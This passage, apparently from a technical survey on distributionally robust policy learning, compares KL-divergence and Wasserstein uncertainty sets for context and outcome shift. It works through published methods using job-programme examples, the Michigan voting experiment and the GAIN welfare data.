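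The comparison slightly favours the method, because the measure is the quantity that the method maximises. In a more independent test, Blanchet and colleagues draw 100 test sets, perturb each in a random direction to a divergence of 0.2, and record the lowest average outcome. The robust policy still scores higher, by 0.2249 to 0.2183 with 500 training cases and by 0.2460 to 0.2437 with 2,500. Its lead shrinks on both measures as the training set grows, from 17% to 3% on the first. So a good part of the advantage in small samples probably comes from steadier learning rather than protection against shift, and Blanchet and colleagues suggest that the method may reduce overfitting.

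### The Michigan voting study

The test on real data uses a field experiment from the August 2006 primary election in Michigan, with 180,002 voters, each from a different household. The experimenters sent each of four letters to a different ninth of the voters and nothing to the rest. In order of increasing social pressure, the letters appealed to civic duty, told voters that researchers were studying them, listed the household's voting record, or listed the neighbours' records too and promised to let the neighbours know who voted this time.

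Whether someone votes is a binary outcome. If turnout were the only goal, the neighbours letter would be best for the population as a whole, and by the result above a joint KL ball could never change the choice of policy. Blanchet and colleagues, however, subtract an offset that depends on the action: 0.30 for no letter, and 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38 for the four letters. They set these offsets close to the average turnout under each action to make the actions comparable. The offsets also make the outcome non-binary, since a voter can contribute 0.70 or −0.30 without a letter and 0.62 or −0.38 with the neighbours letter. Any difference between the robust and the ordinary policies in this study is therefore due to the offsets.

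To create a shift, the study holds out one of the 101 cities at a time, learns small decision trees from the other 100, and uses propensity weights to estimate the trees' value in the held-out city. Cities differ in the ages of their voters and presumably in unrecorded traits such as occupation, so both covariate and concept shift can occur. Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2021) presented the following results in a conference talk, *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*.

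| Policy | Mean over cities | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | Lowest city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.0386 | 0.0991 | −0.1104 | −0.2844 |
| Robust, δ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.0989 | −0.1007 | −0.2321 |
| Robust, δ = 0.2 | 0.0368 | 0.0895 | −0.0785 | −0.2314 |
| Robust, δ = 0.3 | 0.0397 | 0.0864 | −0.0677 | −0.2313 |
| Robust, δ = 0.4 | 0.0383 | 0.0863 | −0.0677 | −0.2312 |

The robust trees do better in the bad cities, improving the 5th percentile by about 0.04, and lose almost nothing on average. The way they achieve this is less impressive, since an example tree for δ = 0.4 assigns no letter to nearly everyone, except unusually old voters and very large households. We would expect this from the variance penalty, because turnout is lowest without a letter, and when turnout is below one half, a lower rate means a smaller variance.

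The way the study measures value may exaggerate the gain. In the trial, five times as many people got no letter as got any one letter, so the propensity-weighted estimate of a policy's value is much less noisy if the policy sends nothing. In a city with 100 voters and average net outcomes near zero, the standard error would be about 0.06 for sending nothing and 0.15 for sending everyone the neighbours letter. The estimates for a policy that sends fewer letters will therefore vary less across small cities and include fewer very low scores, even if the policy's true value varies just as much.

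## Separate divergence budgets for contexts and outcomes

Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Factored DRO*, give each shift a limit of its own. (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization.) One budget, δ_X, limits how far the distribution of contexts may move. The other, δ_Y, limits how far the distribution of outcomes may move in each context and for each action:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_X\|P_X)\le\delta_X,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_{Y(a)\mid X=x}\,\|\,P_{Y(a)\mid X=x}\big)\le\delta_Y\ \text{ for every } x \text{ and } a.$$

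If the adopting government knows that its residents have the same mix of contexts as the trial, it sets δ_X to zero. With δ_Y = 0.223, the two source states that had the same robust value under the joint ball now correctly get different values, 18.2 and 15.5.

### Solving the inner problem first

Fix a policy π. Worsening the outcomes in one context uses up none of the budget in any other. So whatever mix of contexts nature picks, it does best to make outcomes as bad as the budget allows in every context separately. This inner problem is a small KL ball for each context and action, and the dual from the previous section solves it:

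$$q(x,a)=\sup_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-Y(a)/\alpha}\mid X=x\big]-\alpha\,\delta_Y\Big\}.$$

Each context now has a single number, its worst-case mean outcome under the policy. Nature still has to choose the mix of contexts that makes the average of these numbers as low as possible. That is one more KL ball, with its own multiplier λ:

$$V(\pi)=\sup_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-q(X,\pi(X))/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\,\delta_X\Big\}.$$

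If the policy randomises, the average of q(x, a) over its actions takes the place of q(x, π(x)).

In one version of the job programme, the outcome is whether a person finds a job, with δ_Y = 0.01 and δ_X = 0.223. The inner step lowers each success rate as follows.

| Group | Share in source | Without programme | Worst case | With programme | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently unemployed | 80% | 0.60 | 0.530 | 0.58 | 0.510 |
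| Long-term unemployed | 20% | 0.20 | 0.146 | 0.26 | 0.200 |

Suppose again that the law allows only two policies, admit everyone or admit no one. In the source, admitting no one is slightly better, by 0.520 to 0.516. Both policies do worse among the long-term unemployed, so the outer step raises that group's share to 50%. The robust values are then 0.338 for admitting no one and 0.355 for admitting everyone, so the robust choice is to admit everyone. With binary outcomes, a joint ball always ranks policies in the same order as the source. At radius 0.233, the sum of the two budgets, it gives 0.190 for admitting no one and 0.186 for admitting everyone.

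The switch requires a restricted policy class. With binary outcomes, the inner step preserves the order of the actions within each context, so if the policy class is unrestricted, the source-optimal policy stays optimal whatever the mix. Mu and colleagues therefore assume throughout that the policy class cannot represent the best action in every context.

### The chain rule and the joint ball

Write Y for the outcome under the policy. KL divergence splits exactly into a part for each shift:

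$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_X\|P_X)+\mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_{Y\mid X}\|P_{Y\mid X}\big)\Big].$$

If the divergence in every context is at most δ_Y, so is its average. Every population the two budgets allow therefore lies in the joint ball of radius δ_X + δ_Y. The minimum over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set, so the two-budget robust value is never below the joint one at that radius. In the example, the policy of admitting no one has a robust value of 0.338 under the two budgets and 0.190 under the joint one.

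The average in the second term runs over the target's contexts. Mu and colleagues write the rule with the source first, so their average runs over the source's contexts. However, their dual formulas are for balls in D(Q‖P), so the version above applies. The inclusion holds in both versions because δ_Y limits the divergence in every context. The direction would matter if an analyst limited only the average divergence, because a group that makes up 2% of the source and 20% of the target would count ten times as much in the target average as in the source average.

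To contain a target that uses both budgets in full, a joint ball must have a radius of at least δ_X + δ_Y. A ball of that size also contains targets that put the whole sum on contexts or on outcomes, including targets whose outcome shift is concentrated on a few people. If the mix of contexts stays the same and 10% of residents are long-term unemployed, a joint radius of 0.05 permits a divergence of 0.5 in that group's outcomes. A joint ball cannot reproduce the robust values either, since the two budgets in the example rank admitting everyone first of the two policies and no joint radius does.

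Conversely, Mu and colleagues note that under some extra conditions, some pairs of budgets lead to the same policy as a given joint radius. But finding such a pair requires knowing how the worst-case shift would split the joint budget between contexts and outcomes.

One can also divide the budget more finely, by variable. *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits* (2025) uses conditional independence tests to identify which variables shift between environments, and causal models to restrict the uncertainty set so that only those variables can shift. In its experiments, the restricted sets gave more accurate evaluations and lower-variance policies than traditional sets, especially for large shifts.

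### Normal outcomes: a penalty on noise

The inner step has a simple closed form when outcomes are normal. Let Y(a) have mean μ_a(x) and standard deviation σ_a(x) in context x. The average of e^{−Y/α} is then exp(−μ/α + σ²/2α²), so the inner objective becomes

$$\mu_a(x)-\frac{\sigma_a(x)^2}{2\alpha}-\alpha\,\delta_Y.$$

The best multiplier is α = σ_a(x)/√(2δ_Y), and substituting it gives

$$q(x,a)=\mu_a(x)-\sqrt{2\delta_Y}\;\sigma_a(x).$$

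In the worst case, the spread of outcomes stays the same and the mean falls by √(2δ_Y) standard deviations, which is 0.447 when δ_Y = 0.1. An action with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.0 then falls to 0.553, while one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4 falls to 0.621 and so ranks higher. If all actions in a context have the same standard deviation, their ranking doesn't change. The joint ball also penalises noise, but in proportion to the variance and with a single multiplier for the whole population.

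In the running example, the missing warehouse jobs lower the mean earnings of long-term unemployed people who take the course from 11 to 7 thousand dollars. If their earnings have a standard deviation of 4 thousand dollars, this change has a divergence of 4²/(2 × 4²) = 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2 thousand, the same change has a divergence of 2. A KL budget therefore guards against larger changes where outcomes are noisier, but there is no reason to expect the effect of missing warehouse jobs to follow that pattern. A Wasserstein budget for outcomes, which can be combined with a divergence budget for contexts, measures the size of the change instead. The meaning of δ_Y also depends on which covariates the trial recorded, because adding one that predicts earnings lowers the remaining standard deviation, and the same δ_Y then permits a smaller change.

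The normal case also shows how nature divides a joint budget. Suppose the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, and mean outcomes under the policy vary normally across contexts, with mean m and standard deviation s. The two robust values are

$$m-\sigma\sqrt{2\delta_Y}-s\sqrt{2\delta_X}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m-\sqrt{2(\delta_X+\delta_Y)(\sigma^2+s^2)},$$

the second being for the joint ball. They are equal only when the budgets stand in the ratio δ_X : δ_Y = s² : σ², which is how nature splits the joint budget. With s = 3, σ = 4 and 0.02 in each budget, the worst case costs 1.40 under two budgets and 1.41 under the joint ball, hardly a difference. Put the entire 0.04 into contexts and the cost falls to 0.85, while the joint ball still charges 1.41. Separate budgets are therefore worth the trouble mainly when the analyst has reason to think that one shift is much smaller than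 the joint ball would make it. Such cases are common. If the recorded covariates explain 5% of the variance in outcomes, nature spends only 5% of a joint budget on changing the mix of people.

### Estimation with finitely many contexts

Mu and colleagues assume in their theory that there are finitely many contexts and that their distribution in the source is known. The analyst groups the records by context and action, solves the inner dual within each group, and puts the results into the outer dual. The values of q do not depend on the policy, so the analyst computes them once for the entire search. The search alternates between updating λ and improving the policy.

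With high probability, the errors in evaluation and in learning are at most a constant times √(log n · log(|𝒳||𝒜|)/n), where |𝒳| and |𝒜| are the numbers of contexts and actions. The constant is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest context-action pair, so the bound grows faster with the number of contexts than the logarithm alone suggests. The theorem also requires a minimum sample size that grows with 1/p². With 20 contexts, two actions, equally likely pairs and 95% confidence, this minimum is about 23,600 records. The constant also grows like 1/δ_Y², so the bound is uninformative under pure covariate shift, where δ_Y = 0.

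Contexts such as age and past earnings are continuous, so most cells hold at most one record. The practical algorithm replaces the cells with regressions that predict the first five powers of −Y from context and action, then combines the predictions in a Taylor series for e^{−Y/α}. Mu and colleagues found this more stable than predicting the exponential directly, but the convergence theorem does not cover it.

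The series is accurate when Y/α is small. For an outcome of 1, five terms are enough at α = 10. At α = 0.2, the true value is 0.007 but the series gives about −12, so its logarithm is undefined. A small outcome budget δ_Y implies a large α, so the method is safe when δ_Y is small but becomes doubtful as it grows. Mu and colleagues set δ_Y to 0.001 in their main experiments because they expected mostly context shift.

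### Three experiments

The experiments compare the two-budget method with ordinary policy learning, POEM and the joint-ball method. All policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a linear score.

The simulation has 40,000 people in four groups, four actions and binary outcomes. The groups form two pairs, with identical responses within each pair, but the linear score cannot easily represent this. The average success rates in training are as follows.

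| Groups | Share in training | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2 and 4 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Among policies that give everyone the same action, action 3 is best in training, with a success rate of 0.44. Action 1 has a success rate of 0.35 in any mix of groups. Once groups 1 and 3 exceed half the population, action 3 falls below 0.35. Action 1 is therefore the robust choice when the context budget δ_X exceeds 0.223, the divergence between the 80/20 and 50/50 mixes. Its success rate is 0.09 lower than action 3's if the mix does not change and 0.09 higher if the shares reverse.

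The learned policies show the same trade-off. Mu and colleagues keep δ_X fixed for their own method but choose the best setting of the joint ball and of POEM for each test population. The two-budget policy does worse than the ordinary one when the test mix is close to the training mix, but much better as the mixes move apart. Training with the joint ball produces essentially the ordinary policy.

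The Scene task uses about 2,400 images with six labels. The action is to choose a label, and a correct label earns a higher reward. One group of images makes up 70% of the training data but only 15% of the test data. This difference in group shares alone gives a divergence of about 0.65. The policy's only input is three random combinations of the 294 image features. Mu and colleagues form the groups from the true labels, so the shift also changes how likely each label is for a given input, unless the input determines the label. The task therefore contains some concept shift, although they treat it as mainly a context shift. The two-budget method still beats the other three methods, and its test performance improves as δ_X grows.

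The third experiment returns to the Michigan voting data, with about 44,000 voters for training and 12,000 for testing. Mu and colleagues train on one city and test on others, choosing cities whose voters differ strongly in context. The outcome is whether a person votes, minus 0.09 if they are sent any letter, to account for the effort of sending it. The letter about neighbours raises turnout by some 8 percentage points on average, slightly less than the deduction, so a good policy has to find the people whose turnout it raises by more than 9 points. The two-budget method again does best. However, the choice of cities favours a method that expects large context shifts, so we can't infer from this result how well it would do between two typical cities.

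The joint-ball method is more competitive when outcomes are continuous. In a simulation with normal outcomes, it learns good policies, and the two-budget method matches its test performance while giving up less performance in training. Both methods do well in another simulation where only responses shift.

### Concept shift alone

If the target's contexts match the source, or the analyst can correct for the difference by reweighting, only the outcome budget remains. Wang and colleagues solve this case for continuous contexts. The difficulty is that the inner dual needs an average of e^{−Y/α} at each exact context, and exact contexts rarely repeat. They start from an older form of the dual that has a second variable, η:

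$$V_\delta(\pi)=-\,\mathbb E_P\Big[\min_{\alpha\ge0,\;\eta}\ \mathbb E_P\big[\ell(Y;\alpha,\eta)\mid X\big]\Big],\qquad \ell(y;\alpha,\eta)=\alpha\,e^{-(y+\eta)/\alpha-1}+\eta+\alpha\delta.$$

Minimising over η gives back the formula with the logarithm. The longer form contains an average of ℓ with no logarithm around it, so one can fit α and η as functions of context to all records at once, as in a regression. Wang and colleagues do this with splines. For normal outcomes the true solution is α(x) = σ(x)/√(2δ), so the fitted α mostly reflects how noisy outcomes are in each context.

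The analyst splits the data into three folds, using the first to estimate the propensities and the functions α(x) and η(x), and the second to fit a regression that predicts ℓ from context. On the third, the analyst averages the predicted ℓ plus a correction, which is the propensity-weighted prediction error among people who received the policy's action. The folds then swap roles. Errors in the propensities and the regression affect the result only through their product. Errors in α(x) and η(x) also have little effect, because these functions minimise the average of ℓ, which is flat around its minimum, so an error of size ε changes the value by about ε². The robust value therefore converges at the rate 1/√n, with an approximately normal error, if these estimation errors shrink faster than n^{−1/4}.

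The theorem does not cover outcomes that take their lowest value too often. For a binary outcome with δ = 0.1, the success rate must be above 9.5% for every context and action.

Learning is simpler here than with a joint ball, where every candidate policy has its own multiplier. The multiplier in a given context depends only on the action taken there, so one pair of fitted functions per action covers every policy in the class. The policy can then be learned in the ordinary way from a modified score for each person and action, using existing software for fitting decision trees.

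For large samples, the robust regret is with high probability at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\Big(65+8\kappa+\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\Big),$$

where κ is the complexity measure from the previous section, β is the allowed probability of failure, and C grows like one over the smallest propensity ε. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for δ up to 0.2 and large enough n, every method has an expected regret of at least √(N/(nε))/120 on some source population. N is the Natarajan dimension, the largest number of contexts on which the class can produce every combination of two candidate actions. The bounds agree in n and, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of covariates, in the complexity of the class. They differ in how strongly poor overlap hurts, 1/ε against 1/√ε. Compared with the theorem of Mu and colleagues, the upper bound drops the factor of √(log n) and the need for finitely many contexts.

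In the simulation, contexts lie in a five-dimensional ball, and three actions have normal outcomes with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The benchmark is the joint-ball method of Blanchet and colleagues, with estimated propensities. The table gives average robust values under concept shift after 19,500 training records, each over 50 repetitions with a 95% margin of 0.004 or less. The last column gives the exact value of a rule that always picks the action with the highest mean. It is calculated from the normal-outcome formula, assuming contexts are spread evenly over the ball, and is not from Wang and colleagues.

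| δ | Method for concept shift | Joint-ball benchmark | Highest-mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2310 | 0.0664 | 0.248 |
| 0.1 | 0.1678 | 0.0616 | 0.182 |
| 0.2 | 0.0831 | 0.0219 | 0.090 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the benchmark's low scores to its unnecessary protection against covariate shift. The last column casts doubt on this as the main reason, because a rule with no robustness at all scores higher than both learned policies (though it uses the true means and a shallow tree could not represent it). The two criteria also differ little in this design. At δ = 0.05, the joint ball would penalise the noisiest action about 0.16 more than the steadiest, and the outcome budget penalises it 0.19 more, so their best policies should be nearly the same. The low scores may instead come from how the benchmark was trained, or from the spline fit used for scoring, since an imperfect dual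 solution always lowers the estimated value.

A second test supports the same conclusion. For each policy, Wang and colleagues perturb the outcomes of 100 test sets to a divergence of 0.1 and record the lowest average outcome. After 19,500 records, the scores are 0.2167 and 0.2020, a lead of 7%, compared with a factor of nearly three on the first measure. After 7,500 records, they are 0.2075 and 0.1884, with overlapping 95% intervals.

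They also use a randomised experiment with unemployed people in France, where a policy assigns each person to intensive counselling from either a public or a private agency. The outcome is whether the person finds a new job within six months. Their policy again has a higher robust value than the benchmark. Since the outcome is binary, the outcome budget cannot change which agency is better for a given kind of person, so any real difference between the policies must come from the limited depth of the trees or from estimation.

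### Covariate shift alone

The opposite case sets the outcome budget to zero. Mo and colleagues use a different objective here. Let d(X) be +1 for people whom the policy treats and −1 for the rest, and let C(X) be the treatment effect given X. They maximise

$$\inf_{Q_X}\ \mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\big[C(X)\,d(X)\big],$$

the worst-case average gain over doing the opposite for everyone. The objective needs only the treatment effects to carry over to the target.

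Changing the objective from policy value to gain can reverse the shift that nature chooses. In the earnings example, the programme lowers the earnings of recently unemployed people by 1 and raises those of long-term unemployed people by 3. The policy that admits only the long-term unemployed therefore gains 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, an average of 1.4 in the source. With a radius of 0.223, nature minimises policy value by raising the share of the long-term unemployed to 50%, because they earn less. It minimises the gain by removing them altogether, which has the same divergence, log(1/0.8) = 0.223, and leaves a robust gain of 1.

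The two criteria can also lead to different policy choices. At this radius, admitting everyone has a robust value of 15 and admitting no one has 14, but both have a robust gain of −1 because each policy is evaluated on the mix in which it makes the most mistakes. A government that worries about low earnings would use robust value, and one that worries about harming people through wrong assignments would use robust gain.

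Mo and colleagues define their set by bounding a moment of the weights w(X) = q(X)/p(X), with E[w^k] ≤ c^k, which gives the Cressie–Read balls from the previous section. As k goes to infinity, the constraint becomes w(X) ≤ c for every context. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, study this set for a single treatment rather than for learning a policy. They look for the worst average effect in any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the source. This equals the average effect among that share of people whose contexts have the worst effects.

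In an illustration by Mo and colleagues, two covariates are standard normal in the source, and a cubic curve separates people who benefit from people who don't. The policies must be linear. In the target, the covariate means move to 1.47 and 1.96, a combined shift of about 2.4 standard deviations, which puts the target almost exactly on the edge of the set with k = 2 and c = 20.

| Policy | Gain in source | Gain in target |
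|---|---|---|
| Source-optimal linear policy | 0.998 | 0.293 |
| Robust linear policy | 0.625 | 4.823 |
| Best linear policy for that population | 0.998 | 5.310 |

The robust policy gives up 37% of the attainable gain in the source but comes within 9% of the best in the target, where the source-optimal policy loses 94%. Other directions of shift are less favourable. Across all targets whose means move by a similar distance or less, the robust policy's relative regret ranges from 85 percentage points lower than the source-optimal policy's to 37 points higher. When Mo and colleagues use 50 randomised cases from the target to choose c, the range is from 82 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

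The method also tolerates one kind of concept shift. If the treatment effect in each context changes in size but not in sign, the ratio of the new effect to the old acts as a further weight on that context. The guarantee holds as long as the combined weights average one and stay within the limit.

In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) keeps this objective and studies KL, chi-square and bounded-weight sets. For each person, the algorithm computes a doubly robust score that on average equals the treatment effect in that person's context. It then reweights the sample to find the worst case for each policy. The stated regret is of order n^{−1/2}, plus a term for the product of the errors in the propensity and outcome models.

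The problem with this step is that the individual scores also contain the noise in people's outcomes. Suppose a trial assigns treatment by coin toss and finds a success rate of 0.6 with treatment and 0.4 without, in every context. Because the effect is 0.2 everywhere, no change of contexts can lower the gain from treating everyone. But even with a perfect outcome model, the individual scores are +1 for 60% of people and −1 for the other 40%. A reweighting with KL radius 0.1 can reduce the share of +1 scores to 0.378, which makes the estimated worst-case gain −0.244 however large the sample. The reweighting changes outcomes as well as contexts, so the stated rates do not carry over to the covariate-only objective when outcomes are noisy. Jeong and Namkoong avoid this by choosing the worst-hit contexts from a fitted effect function and adding the correction for outcome errors after the minimisation.

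Mandal's main theorem gives faster rates under a margin condition. It requires that few people have treatment effects near zero:

$$\Pr\big(|C(X)|\le t\big)\le (t/\eta)^{a}.$$

Here η is a fixed scale, and a larger a means fewer borderline cases. For a policy class with p parameters and a KL ball, the stated regret is of order (p log n/n)^{(1+a)/(2+a)}, plus the same product of model errors. The exponent is 2/3 for a = 1 and 3/4 for a = 2, and approaches 1 as a grows. To get these rates, the algorithm estimates the dual variables on one part of the data and chooses the policy on another. Using the same sample for both steps gives the estimated worst case a bias of order 1/√n, which would cancel the gain from the margin. The chi-square version holds only for small radii, and Mandal leaves the question open for bounded weights.

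The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the best unrestricted policy. This policy stays optimal under any covariate shift, so source-optimal and robust learning have the same solution. Ordinary policy learning attains the same rate exponents under the same kind of margin condition. The fast rates therefore apply where an analyst with enough data does not need protection from covariate shift.

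Mandal's experiment is based on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The original records are not freely available, so the experiment uses artificial data with county averages modelled on the real ones. Training uses 400 people from each of Riverside, San Diego and Tulare, and testing uses 1,500 from each of Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles. The outcome is employment, and the policies are trees of depth two.

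In this experiment, Mandal deliberately reverses the role of education, so that better-educated people benefit more from training in the training counties and less in the target counties. For someone of average age with two years more schooling than the county average, the programme raises the probability of employment by 0.36 in Riverside and lowers it by 0.17 in Alameda. This is not a covariate shift, because no reweighting of contexts can produce it, and the true targets lie outside the uncertainty set at any radius. The bounded-weight method still does clearly better than ordinary learning in Alameda and Butte. In the training counties, both the bounded-weight and KL methods do better than ordinary learning. Given enough data, ordinary learning would be at least as good as any rival there, so some of the improvement probably comes from steadier learning on a sample of 1,200.

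## Wasserstein balls around outcomes given context

A KL budget for outcomes allows larger changes where outcomes are noisier. Kido instead limits the change in the units of the outcome, such as dollars. In this setting the government knows the mix of contexts among its own residents, T_X, perhaps from a census, but not how those residents will respond. In every context, the distribution of the potential outcomes may move by at most δ in order-1 Wasserstein distance:

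$$\mathcal U(\delta)=\Big\{Q:\ Q_X=T_X,\quad W_1\big(Q_{Y(0),Y(1)\mid X=x},\,P_{Y(0),Y(1)\mid X=x}\big)\le\delta\ \text{ for every }x\Big\}.$$

The distance between outcome pairs (y₀, y₁) and (y₀′, y₁′) is |y₀ − y₀′| + |y₁ − y₁′|, so shifts in both potential outcomes count toward the same radius. The target population can include earnings levels that nobody had in the trial, but it cannot include new kinds of people, because the trial provides no outcome distribution for them on which to centre the ball.

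### The worst case in a single context

Let μ_a(x) be the source mean of Y(a) in context x, and let y_min be the lowest outcome that can occur, such as zero for earnings. Kido shows that the worst-case mean for action a is

$$v_\delta(x,a)=\max\{\mu_a(x)-\delta,\ y_{\min}\}.$$

The proof has two parts. First, the mean of Y(a) can't fall by more than the average distance the outcomes move, which is at most δ. Second, a shift that moves only Y(a), and only downward, can lower the mean by exactly δ, unless the mean reaches y_min first.

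The dual gives the same answer. Suppose nature pays a price λ for each dollar by which it moves an outcome. The worst-case mean is

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_P\Big[\inf_{y'\ge y_{\min}}\big(y'+\lambda\,|Y(a)-y'|\big)\,\Big|\,X=x\Big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

Lowering every outcome by a dollar reduces the mean by a dollar but adds a penalty of λ. When λ ≥ 1, leaving outcomes unchanged minimizes the sum, so the expression in braces equals μ_a(x) − λδ, which is highest at λ = 1. When λ < 1, moving every outcome down to y_min minimizes the sum, and the expression becomes (1 − λ)y_min + λ(μ_a(x) − δ). This is linear in λ, so the maximum is always at λ = 0, where it equals y_min, or at λ = 1, where it equals μ_a(x) − δ. In the KL version, by contrast, Wang and colleagues have to estimate the multiplier from data.

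Many distributions attain the worst case. Suppose long-term unemployed people who take the course earn 8 thousand dollars on average and δ is 2. One worst case lowers everyone's earnings by 2, provided that everyone earns at least 2. Another, which Kido constructs for outcomes that have a lowest value, cuts everyone's earnings by a quarter. In a third, constructed by Adjaho and Christensen, a quarter of the people lose all their earnings and the rest keep theirs. All three change earnings by 2 on average and have a mean of 6. The robust value depends on outcomes only through their mean in each context, so their spread, which matters a great deal with a KL ball, has no effect here.

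The single budget for both potential outcomes also limits changes in treatment effects. A shift that lowers Y(1) by δ uses the whole budget and cannot also raise Y(0), so the average effect in any context changes by at most δ, not 2δ. The single budget also makes the relationship between Y(0) and Y(1) irrelevant, because the worst-case shift changes only the outcome that the policy produces, and a trial identifies the mean of that outcome.

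### One budget for the average change

Adjaho and Christensen reach nearly the same result from a single ball around the whole population. They make it infinitely costly to change X, which leaves the mix of contexts as it was, and bound the average distance that outcomes move by ε. If outcomes have no lowest value, then for every policy

$$\inf_{Q}V(\pi;Q)=V(\pi;P)-\varepsilon.$$

Unlike Kido's set, this one allows the outcome distribution to shift by more than ε in one context if it shifts by less in another. As long as no outcome hits a floor, this freedom does not reduce the worst-case policy value any further, because each unit of the shift budget lowers the policy value by one unit in whichever context it is used.

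The result also holds for Wasserstein distances of order above 1. These penalise large moves more heavily, so a ball of order p > 1 is contained in the order-1 ball of the same radius and its worst case can't be lower. But lowering every outcome by ε gives a distance of exactly ε in every order, so that shift is still in the ball and the worst case is the same. Adjaho and Christensen prove this for all finite p. They also cover a known change in the mix of contexts. If the source is reweighted by q(x)/p(x) and the average move is measured with the same weights, the robust value is the reweighted policy value minus ε.

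### Every policy loses the same amount

Without a binding floor, the robust value in Kido's set is

$$\mathbb E_{T_X}\big[\mu_{\pi(X)}(X)\big]-\delta.$$

The first term is the objective of the naive approach, which assumes that responses carry over unchanged. The second is the same for every policy, so whichever policy is best under the naive approach is also the robust choice, for every δ and every class of policies. If the mix of contexts hasn't changed, that policy is the source-optimal one.

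In the job programme example with a 50/50 target mix, a δ of 4 thousand dollars is just enough for the set to include the state where the course prepares people for warehouse jobs that are missing. In that state, long-term unemployed participants earn 7 thousand dollars instead of 11 thousand.

| Policy | Responses carry over | Robust value, δ = 4 | Course misses the local jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
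| Admit the long-term unemployed | 15.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Admit everyone | 15.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Admit the recently unemployed | 13.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Admit no one | 14.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

The robust choice is to admit the long-term unemployed. If the warehouse jobs are missing, that policy yields 13.5, which is above its guarantee of 11.5 but below the 14 from admitting no one. The earlier two-population set led to the opposite choice because it allowed the programme to fail but held earnings without the programme fixed. The Wasserstein set also allows those earnings to fall by 4. Each policy is judged by its own worst case, which is lower earnings after the course if the government admits people and lower earnings in the ordinary job market if it doesn't.

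Kido reads the result as justifying the naive approach, because an analyst who wrongly assumed that responses carry over has still chosen the policy with the best guarantee. Adjaho and Christensen draw a similar conclusion about existing methods for policy learning. Since every policy loses ε, the robust regret of a learned policy equals its ordinary regret, and the statistical guarantees of those methods still hold unchanged.

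For choosing a policy, though, this invariance seems better read as a defect of the uncertainty set. If the robust ranking always matches the ordinary one, the exercise has only subtracted a number the analyst chose from every policy's value, without testing any policy against a change in responses. The ranking stays the same because every action gets the same budget, which assumes that outcomes with a new training course could change by as much between states as outcomes without one. Nothing in the trial supports that assumption, and it's implausible for many programmes.

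Suppose instead that the outcome of action a may fall by δ_a. The worst-case mean becomes μ_a(x) − δ_a, and an unrestricted policy admits a person only if their treatment effect exceeds δ₁ − δ₀. With δ₁ = 4 and δ₀ = 0, the long-term unemployed, who gain 3 in the trial, don't qualify, and the robust choice is to admit no one. If the budget δ(x) varies with context but is the same for both actions, every policy loses the average of δ(X), and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Kido suggests that a policymaker who finds the worst case too conservative could maximise a weighted average of the worst and best cases. When δ is the same for both actions and no upper limit binds, the best case is μ_a(x) + δ, so this weighted average also differs from the naive objective by a constant.

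The result changes when the objective is the gain over treating no one, E[(Y(1) − Y(0))π(X)], which Adjaho and Christensen also study. The worst-case gain is the source gain minus ε for every policy that treats anybody, and zero for the policy that treats nobody. The ranking among policies that treat someone is therefore unchanged, but if the best policy's source gain is less than ε, the robust choice is to treat nobody. This threshold is the same for a policy that treats 1% of people as for one that treats everyone, because ε limits only the average shift, which can be concentrated on the few who are treated.

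With a separate budget in each context, nature can't do that. The gain falls by δ only where the policy treats, so the robust gain is

$$\mathbb E_{T_X}\big[\pi(X)\,(C(X)-\delta)\big],$$

where C(X) is the treatment effect given X, and the best unrestricted policy treats exactly those people whose effect exceeds δ. In the 50/50 target, admitting the long-term unemployed gains 1.5 per resident over admitting no one. With a radius of 2, the average budget turns this into a loss of 0.5, so the government would cancel the programme. The context-by-context budget leaves a gain of 0.5, since each long-term unemployed person still gains at least 1, and the programme goes ahead.

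### When the lowest outcome matters

The loss is no longer constant when earnings are too low to be reduced by the full amount. Kido illustrates this with two groups and outcomes that can't fall below zero, and the running example behaves the same way. Suppose again that the law allows only two policies, admitting everyone or admitting no one. Mean earnings in the two groups are 19 and 11 with the programme, and 20 and 8 without it.

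| Policy | δ = 0 | δ = 4 | δ = 10 | δ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 15.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Admit no one | 14.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Up to δ = 8, the worst-case value of each policy falls by a dollar for each dollar of radius. Beyond that, the worst-case mean for long-term unemployed people without the programme is zero and can't fall further, so the value of admitting no one falls only half as fast as that of admitting everyone. The two policies tie at δ = 10, and at larger radii admitting no one has the higher worst-case value.

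The reversal isn't a sensible form of caution. At δ = 11, the worst-case earnings of the long-term unemployed are zero under either policy, so the 3 thousand dollars they gain from the course in the trial doesn't affect the criterion. The criterion depends only on the recently unemployed, who earn 1 thousand dollars more without the course. In general, the floor puts more weight on people with high expected earnings and none on people whose expected earnings are below δ, whereas a joint KL ball puts more weight on people with low expected earnings.

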